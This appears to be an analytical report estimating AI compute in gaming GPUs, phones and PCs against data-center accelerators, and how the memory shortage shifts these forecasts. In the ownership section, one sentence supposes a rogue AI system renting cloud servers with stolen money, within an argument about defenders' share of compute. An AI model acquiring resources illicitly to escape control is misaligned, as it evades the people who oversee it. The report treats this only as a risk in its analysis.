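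| 32 GB | 0.4% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| All | 57.8% | 95 | 143 | 0.096 | 14 | 21 |

The central estimate for gaming cards is 14 million H100e by operations, with a plausible range of 7 to 20 million. Phones and PCs with NPUs hold about twice as much, 28 million, spread across 1.41 billion devices. The average gaming card performs almost five times as many operations per second as the average device in that group. By bandwidth, gaming cards hold 21 million H100e, three-quarters of the 28 million in phones and PCs.

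Expensive cards with 24 GB or more of memory supply only about 9 percent of the operations, while 8 GB cards supply over a third because there are so many of them. After scaling, there are about 1.7 million RTX 4090s, compared with the 130,000 that Byrnes thought Nvidia had sold by early 2023.

### How many cards can hold a 30-billion-weight model

A dense model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per weight. About 32 million cards have at least 16 GB, so in theory they can all hold it. If November's memory table is accurate for 16 GB cards, the number is closer to 50 million.

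In practice a 16 GB card can barely hold the model, because the screen and the model's working data take up some of the same memory. An RTX 5080 could generate up to 64 tokens a second with the whole model in its memory. If 2 GB of the weights must stay in the PC's main memory, the limit drops to about 22. That is still faster than most people read, but slow for a program that works through long chains of reasoning.

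A card with 24 GB has 9 GB to spare and runs the model at full speed, up to 67 tokens a second on an RTX 4090, but only about 4.7 million cards have that much memory. The number of usable cards is therefore 32 million if the task tolerates a short context or a slower pace, and 4.7 million if it tolerates neither. Owners of 16 GB cards can also choose a slightly smaller model, such as Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion weights, which leaves 2.5 GB free.

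Two ordinary cards in one PC can split an AI model between them, but few gaming PCs have two. Splitting a model between PCs over a home network is much slower.

### Laptops and consoles

The total includes laptop graphics chips, estimated from the Steam survey because the shipment count omits them. Laptop chips are slower than desktop cards with the same name. An RTX 4060 in a thin laptop may run at little more than half the speed of the desktop card. Laptops make up about 16 percent of the qualifying cards on Steam but 10 percent of their computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* reported that notebook chips were sustaining the market in the second quarter of 2026, so their share may grow.

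Gaming laptops with an NPU appear in both this count and the earlier count of AI PCs, so adding the numbers of devices would count them twice. The compute totals can be added without double counting, because the NPU and the graphics chip are separate processors.

The total excludes consoles because Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo allow only approved software on them, so owners cannot install a program that runs open-weight models. A few people break these restrictions on particular versions of a console's software, but the manufacturers close the gaps with updates. Sony has sold more than 90 million PlayStation 5s, each with 16 GB of memory that it reads at 448 GB a second, as fast as an RTX 5060. By bandwidth, these would add about 12 million H100e, more than half the total for all gaming cards. The exclusion would need revisiting if a company released an official tool for running AI on its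 console.

### Gains per generation since 2018

Nvidia has shipped about 90 percent of recent desktop cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*, so its product cycle largely determines how fast gaming hardware improves. The table gives dense 8-bit speed, memory and bandwidth for the top card and a mid-range card from each generation.

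| Generation (first cards) | Top card | Mid-range card |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 20 (2018) | 2080 Ti: 215 TOPS, 11 GB, 616 GB/s | 2060: 103 TOPS, 6 GB, 336 GB/s |
| RTX 30 (2020) | 3090: 285 TOPS, 24 GB, 936 GB/s | 3060: 102 TOPS, 12 GB, 360 GB/s |
| RTX 40 (2022) | 4090: 661 TOPS, 24 GB, 1,008 GB/s | 4060: 121 TOPS, 8 GB, 272 GB/s |
| RTX 50 (2025) | 5090: 838 TOPS, 32 GB, 1,792 GB/s | 5060: 154 TOPS, 8 GB, 448 GB/s |

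Nvidia's top card became 3.9 times as fast in a little over six years, or about 24 percent faster each year. The mid-range card became only 1.5 times as fast, or 6.6 percent faster each year. Much of the difference comes from price. The top card's list price doubled from $999 to $1,999, while the mid-range card's fell from $349 to $299. Speed per dollar improved by about 10 percent a year for both.

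Speed also grew unevenly. The RTX 4090 was more than twice as fast as the card before it, while the 5090 was 27 percent faster than the 4090. Memory grew even less regularly. The top card stayed at 24 GB for two generations, and the mid-range card that followed the 3060 had 4 GB less. Someone who replaces an RTX 3060 with a 5060 gets 50 percent more operations per second but can no longer fit a 10 GB model in the card's memory. This is an ordinary upgrade, since the 3060 is still the second most common card on Steam, and it would reduce the number of machines that can run mid-sized models.

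Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, expects the shortage of memory, which AI data centers are buying up, to affect future cards as well. He warns that manufacturers may keep memory capacity steady for longer, change their configurations or raise prices. He also notes that a projection of graphics memory through 2028 assumes it will keep increasing, which current prices make uncertain.

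### What a later next generation would do

Nvidia's last three generations arrived 24 to 27 months apart, which pointed to an RTX 60 series in early 2027. Leakers now report that the series has slipped to 2028, and that Nvidia has held back the RTX 50 Super, a refresh of the current cards, because of the cost of its memory chips. Neither report comes from Nvidia, which told reporters in January 2026 that memory supply was constrained and that it was still shipping every GeForce model. The shipment figures are consistent with the reports, since Peddie attributed the weak third quarter partly to the lack of product launches.

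The refresh matters more for memory than for speed. Earlier leaks described 24 GB versions of the RTX 5070 Ti and 5080, using 3 GB memory chips instead of 2 GB ones. About 8 million of the existing 16 GB versions are in use after scaling. If they all had 24 GB, almost 13 million cards would comfortably run the 30-billion-weight model, instead of 4.7 million.

A delay to the RTX 60 series lowers annual growth even if the new cards are as good as expected. If a generation multiplies speed by *g* and arrives *m* months after the last, then

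annual growth = *g*^(12/*m*) − 1.

The average gain per generation since 2018 was 1.57 times for the top card and 1.14 times for the mid-range card. A wait of 36 months between generations instead of 25 would cut the top card's growth from 24 percent a year to 16 percent, and the mid-range card's from 6.6 percent to 4.6 percent. If the wait lasted about 46 months, until late 2028, the top card's growth would fall to 13 percent a year. Nvidia could offset some of this with a larger gain, since it would have more time and probably a better manufacturing process, but the jump from the 4090 to the 5090 shows that a longer wait does not guarantee a larger gain.

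The mix of cards in use would keep improving for a while even without new models, because people are still replacing cards from 2020 and 2021 with 2025 models. The pace depends on prices. Third-quarter shipments usually rise 13.6 percent over the second quarter, according to Peddie, but in 2026 they fell 9.9 percent. He attributed part of the drop to gamers who had bought early to avoid price increases, which leaves fewer buyers for the following quarters.

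Peddie forecasts that shipments will fall by an average of 9.1 percent a year from 2025, to 33.6 million boards in 2028. Because 2026 shipments are running at about the 2025 level, reaching that figure would take a fall of nearly 14 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Even then, on the five-year curve, about 213 million boards would be in use at the end of 2028, about as many as now. The total compute of gaming cards could then grow only through owners replacing slow cards with faster ones.

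## Revising device forecasts for the memory shortage

Rising memory prices made desktop AI machines more expensive, cut PC sales in late 2026 and, according to leakers, delayed Nvidia's RTX 60 cards. The same factories make memory for consumer devices and data centers, so a forecast that extends the past growth of each separately would count some of the same chips twice.

### How data centers take memory from phones and PCs

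Computers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on, including the weights of a running model. NAND flash is slower and keeps files when the power is off. The low-power memory in phones, the DDR5 modules in PCs and servers, the graphics memory on gaming cards and the HBM on accelerators are all types of DRAM.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, in cleanrooms that take years to build. Until they finish new ones, they can only divide a limited output among their customers. IDC (2025) called this a zero-sum game, because a wafer used for HBM in an Nvidia accelerator can't be used for memory in a phone. It expected DRAM supply to grow 16 percent in 2026 and NAND supply 17 percent, both less than usual.

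Manufacturers prioritized their most profitable products. In mid-2025, HBM3e, the HBM on the newest accelerators, sold for more than four times the price of DDR5, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Margins Top HBM, Price Forecast Up* (2026) reported that by January 2026 ordinary server memory had become more profitable than HBM. Server memory is nearly the same product as PC memory, so PC makers now compete with all server buyers as well as accelerator buyers.

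Cloud companies also sign contracts that reserve memory well in advance. These contracts and other fixed AI orders now take up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to IDC estimates reported by Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. Other buyers bid for the rest. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026, I-Connect007 reported. By August, memory cost device makers more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*.

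Unlike the buyer of a $25,000 accelerator, the maker of a $100 phone cannot absorb such increases. Even for PCs, Gartner expected memory to reach 23 percent of the cost of parts, up from 16 percent in 2025. Some device makers could not get enough memory at any price they were willing to pay. Cristiano Amon, head of the phone-chip company Qualcomm, said in February that the availability of memory would determine the size of the phone market (China Daily, 2026).

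An H100 has 80 GB of memory, as much as ten phones with 8 GB each. HBM takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so one H100 uses as much memory silicon as about 30 phones. With 35-TOPS NPUs, those phones would together have held about 0.5 H100e. Moving the memory to data centers therefore raises the world's total AI compute but slows the growth of AI compute in consumer devices.

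Data centers are also paying more for memory because of the shortage. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would raise their capital spending by 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027, and that memory's share of that spending would grow from 47 percent in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027. If their capital spending in 2025 was 100, they would spend 93 on memory in 2026 and 202 in 2027, while their spending on everything else would fall from 105 to 95. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of memory revenue, so 68 percent may be too high. Still, much of the growth in cloud spending appears to be going to higher memory prices rather than more machines.

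### How IDC's forecasts moved

In November 2025 IDC expected PC shipments to fall 2.4 percent in 2026, according to Itdaily's *IDC expects sharp decline in PC sales*. A few weeks later IDC added two worse scenarios, with declines of 5 and 9 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026* (2025). By late February IDC (2026) forecast a decline of 11.3 percent, worse than either scenario. IDC repeated that figure in March (Ubrani and Reith, 2026) and kept it in June.

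In its latest forecast, published on December 2, IDC expects shipments of 255 million PCs in 2026 and 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005. It expects phone shipments of 1.09 billion in 2026 and 953 million in 2027, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

| When IDC made the forecast | PCs, 2026 | PCs, 2027 | Phones, 2026 | Phones, 2027 | Expected easing of the shortage |
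|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −2.4% | | | | |
| February 2026 | −11.3% | flat | −12.9% | +1.9% | prices stable by mid-2027 |
| Spring 2026 | −11.3% | | −13.9% | | not before the end of 2027 |
| August 2026 | | | −16.7% | | prices rising until at least 2028 |
| December 2026 | −13.9% | −11.2% | −14.0% | −12.6% | second half of 2028 |

The forecast for 2026 changed most between November and February, and the larger changes after that were to 2027. IDC's February percentages implied about 1.13 billion phones in 2027, and it now expects 15 percent fewer. IDC also moved back the date it expects the shortage to end, by at least a year in a little over nine months. Popal and Jeronimo (2026) wrote in February that memory prices would stabilize by mid-2027, and IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) ruled out meaningful relief before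 the end of 2027.

IDC has raised a forecast only for phones. Between August and December, it raised its 2026 forecast by about 35 million phones and cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million. The combined forecast for the two years fell by less than 2 percent, so much of the revision may reflect shops and buyers purchasing phones earlier to avoid price increases.

PC makers and shops did this. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) put third-quarter shipments at 62.7 million, down 20.1 percent from a year earlier and 9.1 percent from the second quarter, although the third quarter is normally larger. IDC attributed the drop largely to companies that had stocked up earlier in the year. The second quarter's decline was only 3.8 percent, revised from the 4.9 percent first reported in *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026). Quarterly shipments are therefore a poor measure of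 how many machines people started using, and yearly totals are safer.

IDC's totals also don't match Gartner's. A 13.9 percent fall to 255 million implies that manufacturers shipped about 296 million PCs in 2025, while Gartner counted 270.2 million, so the two firms evidently count different sets of machines. Comparing IDC's 2026 total with Gartner's 2025 total would hide most of the decline. Applying IDC's percentages to Gartner's base is better, and gives about 233 million PCs in 2026 and 207 million in 2027. The earlier count of AI PCs assumed 242 million PCs for 2026. Using 233 million instead lowers the estimate of AI PCs in use at the end of that year by less than 2 percent, so the earlier count doesn't need revising. The shortage affects the number added in later years much more.

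### When the shortage might end

IDC expects the memory shortage to ease in the second half of 2028. Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and the Chinese manufacturer CXMT plan to expand capacity that year, but IDC expects much of it to go first to AI and server customers, who bring higher margins. It forecasts that shipments will then grow by only 4.0 percent for PCs and 3.1 percent for phones, leaving both markets at least 20 percent below 2025. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, also expected the shortage to worsen in 2027 as manufacturers signed more long-term contracts. Hunt (2026), in *The cheap PC is becoming an endangered species*, reported IDC's view that PC sales would not rebound even if AI demand cooled.

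TrendForce is more optimistic. It expects DRAM prices to rise 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second, and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). It expects contract prices for every type of DRAM to start falling in the first quarter of 2028. This forecast depends on growth in server shipments slowing while the supply of memory keeps growing, according to *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) from the Japanese phone site すまほん!!.

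TrendForce sees some signs of weaker demand. Chinese cloud companies, which are short of GPUs and have large stocks of memory, began cutting their 2027 orders late in 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. TrendForce expects NAND output to grow 25 to 30 percent in 2027 and NAND prices to begin falling in the first quarter. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell also expects the gap between memory supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as manufacturers expand, according to Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*.

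The two forecasts are closer than they look. TrendForce's quarterly increases compound to between 8 and 31 percent over 2027, so even if TrendForce is right, DRAM would cost more at the end of that year than at the end of 2026. It also expects DRAM to remain scarce throughout 2027. Cheaper NAND would reduce the cost of a phone or PC but would not help it hold a larger model in working memory. The firms mainly disagree about whether the shortage will ease early or late in 2028, and about how buyers will respond to high prices before then. IDC expects PC shipments to fall 11.2 percent in 2027, while TrendForce's *Rising Costs Threaten Notebook Demand in 2027* (2026) forecast only a low single-digit decline for laptops.

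If DRAM prices rise by more than 8 percent in the second quarter of 2027, TrendForce's price forecast is wrong. If prices are flat by the third quarter, the forecast is on track, though IDC could still be right about shipments. Laptop sales for all of 2027 will test the two shipment forecasts. First-half sales alone would be misleading because companies stocked up in early 2026, so almost any later figure will look weak by comparison.

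Server orders matter most, since TrendForce's prediction of falling prices depends on them. So far the evidence favors IDC, because North American cloud companies quickly bought the DRAM that Chinese companies had given up. IDC's record of pushing back its date for the end of the shortage also suggests planning for a late end, although its August phone forecast shows it can be too pessimistic. A reasonable central case uses IDC's shipment forecast through 2027 and its small rebound in 2028, with TrendForce's earlier relief as the high case.

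### Correcting a device forecast

Cutting a pre-shortage forecast of added compute by the same percentage as shipments would be wrong, because the lost shipments are mostly devices with little AI compute. A better correction adjusts four factors separately: the number of units, the AI-capable share, the memory in each device and the age at which owners replace it.

If *S* and *h* are again the year's shipments and their AI-capable share, and *c* is the average H100e of each AI-capable device, then

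added compute = *S* × *h* × *c*.

Memory determines how many of the *S* × *h* devices can run a given model, although it doesn't appear in this formula. The age at which people replace their devices affects how long earlier devices stay in the total.

The shortage lowers *S* and raises *h*. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) reported that manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025 and that IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. This drop of 353 million is larger than the 314 million decline expected for the whole market, so shipments of phones above $200 would rise from about 734 million to 773 million. Part of this rise comes from price increases that move the same phones into a higher bracket. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10 to 30 percent, and a 20 percent increase turns a $170 phone into a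 $204 phone with the same chip.

The collapse in shipments of the cheapest phones removes almost no phones that can run generative models, because those usually cost more than $400 wholesale. This fits IDC's forecast that iPhone shipments will fall only 2.8 percent in 2027, compared with 15.8 percent for Android phones.

For 2026 and 2027, the table combines IDC's shipment figures with Counterpoint's forecast GenAI shares of 45 and 52 percent. It assumes that the average new GenAI phone improves from 40 to 44 TOPS. This gain is smaller than the 30 percent a year that Futuresource estimates for phone NPUs, because many buyers choose models with older chips. The middle column shows the result of mistakenly leaving the GenAI share unchanged.

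| Phones | 2026 | 2027, share unchanged | 2027, share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments, millions | 1,090 | 953 | 953 |
| GenAI share | 45% | 45% | 52% |
| GenAI phones shipped, millions | 490 | 429 | 496 |
| Average speed, TOPS | 40 | 44 | 44 |
| Added compute, millions of H100e | 9.9 | 9.5 | 11.0 |

Shipments fall 12.6 percent, yet added compute rises 11 percent. If the share had not changed, added compute would appear to fall 4 percent. The result depends on Counterpoint's estimate of a 52 percent share, which dates from June, before the latest cuts to the shipment forecasts. IDC has since removed mostly cheap phones from its forecast, so the true share is more likely above 52 percent than below it, unless richer buyers also start to postpone purchases.

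PCs show less of this effect. If PC shipments fall from 233 million in 2026 to 207 million in 2027, the AI share would have to rise from 40 to 45 percent to keep sales of AI PCs level at 93 million. The link between price and AI hardware is also weaker. Apple's low-cost MacBook Neo has an NPU, like every recent Mac. According to IDC's Jitesh Ubrani in Windows Central's *PC shipments plunged in early 2026*, competition from the Neo is keeping some other cheap laptops on sale.

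The dispute over when the shortage will end makes little difference to the compute added in 2027. Counterpoint expects phone shipments to fall only 6 percent that year. If 52 percent of the phones shipped qualified as GenAI phones, there would be about 37 million more of them than under IDC's forecast, adding 0.8 million H100e to the 11 million. Applying TrendForce's milder decline for laptops to all PCs would add about 0.2 million.

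### When memory per device falls

Manufacturers can also save memory by putting less in each device. In February, IDC expected a phone that would have had 12 GB to ship with 8 GB, and basic PCs to have less memory too. This doesn't change the compute total, because the NPU is as fast as before.

A model with 14 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 7 GB. A phone with 12 GB of memory can hold it alongside the operating system, and memory bandwidth of 60 GB a second would allow up to about 8 tokens a second. A phone with 8 GB cannot hold it in practice. If half of the 490 million GenAI phones sold in 2026 had at least 12 GB, and that share dropped to 35 percent in 2027 (both shares are invented), the number of new phones able to run the model would fall from 245 million to 173 million, or 29 percent, while added compute rose by 11 percent.

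The number of high-memory devices in use can also fall, as happens when gamers replace a 12 GB RTX 3060 with an 8 GB RTX 5060. If owners retire more 12 GB phones in a year than they buy, fewer remain in use, even though total compute keeps growing.

Average memory per phone can hide this loss. In a market of 100 phones, 40 might have 4 GB, 40 have 8 GB and 20 have 12 GB, for an average of 7.2 GB. If manufacturers sell 15 phones with 4 GB, 50 with 8 GB and 10 with 12 GB a year later, the average rises to 7.7 GB because sales of 4 GB phones have fallen from 40 to 15, even though sales of 12 GB phones have halved. A forecaster in 2027 should therefore check the memory sizes of that year's new models before using an older trend.

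### Replacement age

If people buy 314 million fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025, either fewer people will have phones or owners will keep about that many old ones for longer. Gartner expects both. It predicted that in 2026 buyers of basic phones would leave the market five times as fast as buyers of premium ones, and that others would keep their phones longer or buy used ones. A forecast that cuts sales but keeps the old survival curve subtracts the lost purchases but leaves out the old phones that people kept instead.

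Steady sales of 1.27 billion phones a year and a five-year life would keep about 6.3 billion phones in use. With sales of 953 million, owners would have to keep each phone for about 6.7 years to maintain that number. Six years is a more sensible assumption than 6.7, since some people will give up their phones and sales should recover a little in 2028.

Longer phone lifetimes add little to the AI-capable total today, because most of the phones people are keeping are too old to count as AI-capable. The effect grows as the first GenAI phones age. Manufacturers shipped about 260 million GenAI phones in 2024, 452 million in 2025 and 490 million in 2026. At the end of 2030, about 650 million of them would still be in use on the five-year curve, and 870 million on the six-year curve. Most of the extra 220 million would be phones with 35-TOPS chips, whose owners would have bought faster phones if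 the shortage had not raised prices.

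## Measuring the growth of data-center accelerators

New phones added about 10 million H100e to the dispersed pool in 2026. Accelerator makers probably sold about three times as much compute to data-center operators that year, and their sales were growing much faster. Few of them publish how many chips they sell, so the data-center figures are also estimates. The most complete estimates are in Epoch AI's database, which covers the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon since 2022.

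### From revenue to chips

Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the compute in the database, and its revenue is public. For each quarter, Epoch AI takes Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products, subtracts 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services, and splits the rest among chip models based on what executives told investors about the sales mix. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips, and converts that number to H100e.

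Price is the least certain input when estimating chip sales from revenue. Epoch AI calculated that the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, brought in about $126 billion. That would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion. Epoch AI used average prices that fell from about $31,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and its model gives 4.3 million chips.

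The model gives 2.54 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025, while Huang's figure was 3 million. Using Huang's counts for both generations would add 460,000 Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 H100e each, and remove 300,000 Hopper chips. This would raise the world total at that time by about 0.85 million H100e, or only 5 percent.

Estimates for the other makers are based on less evidence. AMD's come from revenue, like Nvidia's. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip designer that also oversees their manufacture. Epoch AI therefore estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's financial results, and the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed some sales volumes, Cambricon publishes unit sales in its annual report, and the figures for Huawei combine analysts' counts.

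Epoch AI publishes an error range with most figures. For the last quarter of 2023, the range is 356,000 to 501,000 chips for Nvidia's H100 and 289,000 to 507,000 for Google's TPU v5e, which is proportionally much wider. Epoch AI lists 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips for each of the first three quarters of 2024, which suggests that analysts spread a yearly total evenly.

### The total so far

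Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to January 8, announced a cumulative total of more than 15 million H100e. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put the total at roughly 20 million. Most of the difference is one more quarter of sales rather than four months of growth, because the May figure is for the end of 2025 and the same article gives about 16 million for the end of September.

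| Date | H100e sold since the start of 2022, millions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.3 | Sum of Epoch AI's quarterly figures |
| End of 2023 | 1.6 | Sum of Epoch AI's quarterly figures |
| September 2024 | 5.0 | Sum of Epoch AI's quarterly figures |
| September 2025 | 16 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 20 | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | about 32 | Extrapolated |
| End of 2026 | about 50 | Extrapolated |

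The last two rows apply Epoch AI's growth rate to its late-2025 totals, which imply sales of about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales then rose 26 percent each quarter, or 2.5-fold a year, the total reached about 31 million by mid-2026 and will be about 49 million at the end of the year. A separate Epoch AI estimate, that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, gives about 33 million for mid-2026. The 4 million figure is imprecise because it is the difference between two rounded numbers. If the true figure was 3 million or 5 million, the total for the end of 2026 would be 42 million or 57 million.

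### Why 2.5 times a year replaced 3.3

Epoch AI's earlier estimate was growth of 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, fitted a single trend to quarterly sales since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026) treated the boom year of 2023 separately and found that quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold that year and about 2.5 times a year from 2024 to mid-2026.

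The two results are consistent. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply sales by 6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5, an average of about 3.3 times a year. The old figure described the whole period fairly, but using it as a forecast extended the effect of a single year into the future. Over four years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies sales by 119, and growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies them by 39.

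Accelerator sales grew unusually fast in 2023. Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022, when the chip was new, and 422,000 a year later, after ChatGPT had set off a rush to buy. Over the same period, quarterly sales of all accelerators in the database rose from about 91,000 H100e to 534,000. The old trend may also have been slightly too steep because the January 2026 version of the data includes chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from the start of 2024, and they make up a quarter of the total for the first three months of that year.

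Epoch AI earlier estimated growth of 2.3 times a year since 2019 for Nvidia alone. The recent rate of 2.5 times a year is close to that long-run rate, and 2023 looks like the exception.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the slowdown was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded revenue from its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Google's orders were still rising fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter, equal to 2 million H100e and twice the compute of the quarter before.

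In the year to September 2025, the total in the table grew 3.2-fold, faster than quarterly sales, because the surge of 2023 had started from a very small base. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total's growth rate will gradually approach that of sales.

### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's total counts chips when they are sold, but a chip may wait months in a warehouse for a building, cooling equipment or a power connection. If chips start running one quarter after delivery, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were. The correction is large because sales are growing rapidly, so many of the chips were bought recently. With the same delays, only about 31 to 39 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026.

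The total also includes chips that owners have since retired. Epoch AI thinks accelerators probably last three to six years. Retirements have little effect on the total so far, because combined sales in 2022 and 2023 were 1.6 million H100e, about 3 percent of the total for the end of 2026. They will matter more if sales growth slows, since by 2030 some of the far larger purchases of 2025 and 2026 will be near the end of their useful lives.

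The total leaves out smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras, but this probably understates it by far less than the installation delay overstates it. Nvidia's L40, a less powerful data-center chip, has no separate entry, and Epoch AI's method includes its revenue in the Hopper total. The effect is probably small, since one analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023, compared with about $126 billion for the Hopper chips over several years.

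### Memory bandwidth and the Inference Performance Index

Measuring chips by operations per second leaves out much of what makes newer chips better at running models. The H200 counts as one H100e, although it has 141 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to meet American export rules for China, counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it reads its memory faster than an H100.

Epoch AI therefore also adds up the memory bandwidth of the accelerators shipped. By the end of 2025 the total was about 70 million terabytes a second (range 68 to 75 million) and had been growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. Dividing by the H100's 3.35 terabytes a second gives about 21 million H100e by bandwidth, almost the same as the 20 million by operations.

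The growth rate of 4.1 for memory bandwidth appears to describe the running total since 2022, while the rates of 2.5 and 3.3 describe quarterly sales. The running total of computing power also grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, from about 0.28 million H100e at the end of 2022 to 20 million at the end of 2025. Comparing the 4.1 for memory bandwidth with the 2.5 for computing power would therefore wrongly suggest that bandwidth had grown much faster.

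A better comparison of chips should consider how they work together. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so operators split them across dozens. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts that a token needs may be on other chips, and the chips must exchange data many times for every token. An accelerator with fast arithmetic but slow links would spend much of its time waiting for data.

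*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which rates chips on their memory and the links between chips as well as their operations per second. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index's unit is the GB300, the server version of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chip, instead of the H100.

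Any such index has to assume a type of work, because the same hardware can perform very differently. Nexithon Technologies reports two test results from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked chips. With 1,536 requests at once, it produced about 48,900 tokens a second, or 32 for each user, and some users waited nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, it produced about 800 tokens a second, or 161 for each user, and the first token nearly always arrived within about a fifth of a second. Total output was 61 times as high in the first test as in the second.

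In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to chip sales to measure capacity for running agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps and repeatedly read long records of what they have done. The world's capacity for this work grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while total 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. The difference comes mostly from newer chips with more memory and faster links, and Li expects growth to slow.

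Measuring in H100-equivalents (H100e) therefore understates how quickly data centers are pulling ahead in this kind of work. Home computers have, at best, fast memory inside each machine, and the internet connections between them are slow. For a model too big for one PC, an index that included the speed of these connections would rate home computers as a group much lower than a count of their operations does.

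### Who owns the stock

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The 2025 share amounts to about 14 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold.

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they need from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using at the end of 2025:

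| Developer | H100e, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, between 38 and 51 percent of the compute then running. The rest did other work, such as ranking posts and advertisements, or served the cloud companies' other customers. Renting also complicates the share argument, which counts data-center compute toward the defenders' total, because a rogue system could use stolen money to rent cloud servers.

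Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has a capacity of roughly 100,000 H100e, about 7 percent of that of the largest American data center.

### Memory and packaging supply

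Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processors limited accelerator production in 2025, while the processors themselves were easier to obtain. Manufacturers can expand packaging faster than memory, because increasing memory output requires new cleanrooms, which are slow to build. This slow construction also keeps phones and PCs short of DRAM.

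Makers can partly avoid the memory limit by getting more operations from each gigabyte, but the H100e rating of such a chip would overstate its performance. Memory supply might therefore slow growth in inference capacity before it slows growth in H100e.

### Electricity

Each new generation of accelerators does more work with the same power. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, uses about 1,270 watts for each H100e of capacity, the H100 uses 700, and the B200, from late 2024, uses about 400. Efficiency tripled in a little over four years, but purchases have grown much faster, so total power use keeps rising.

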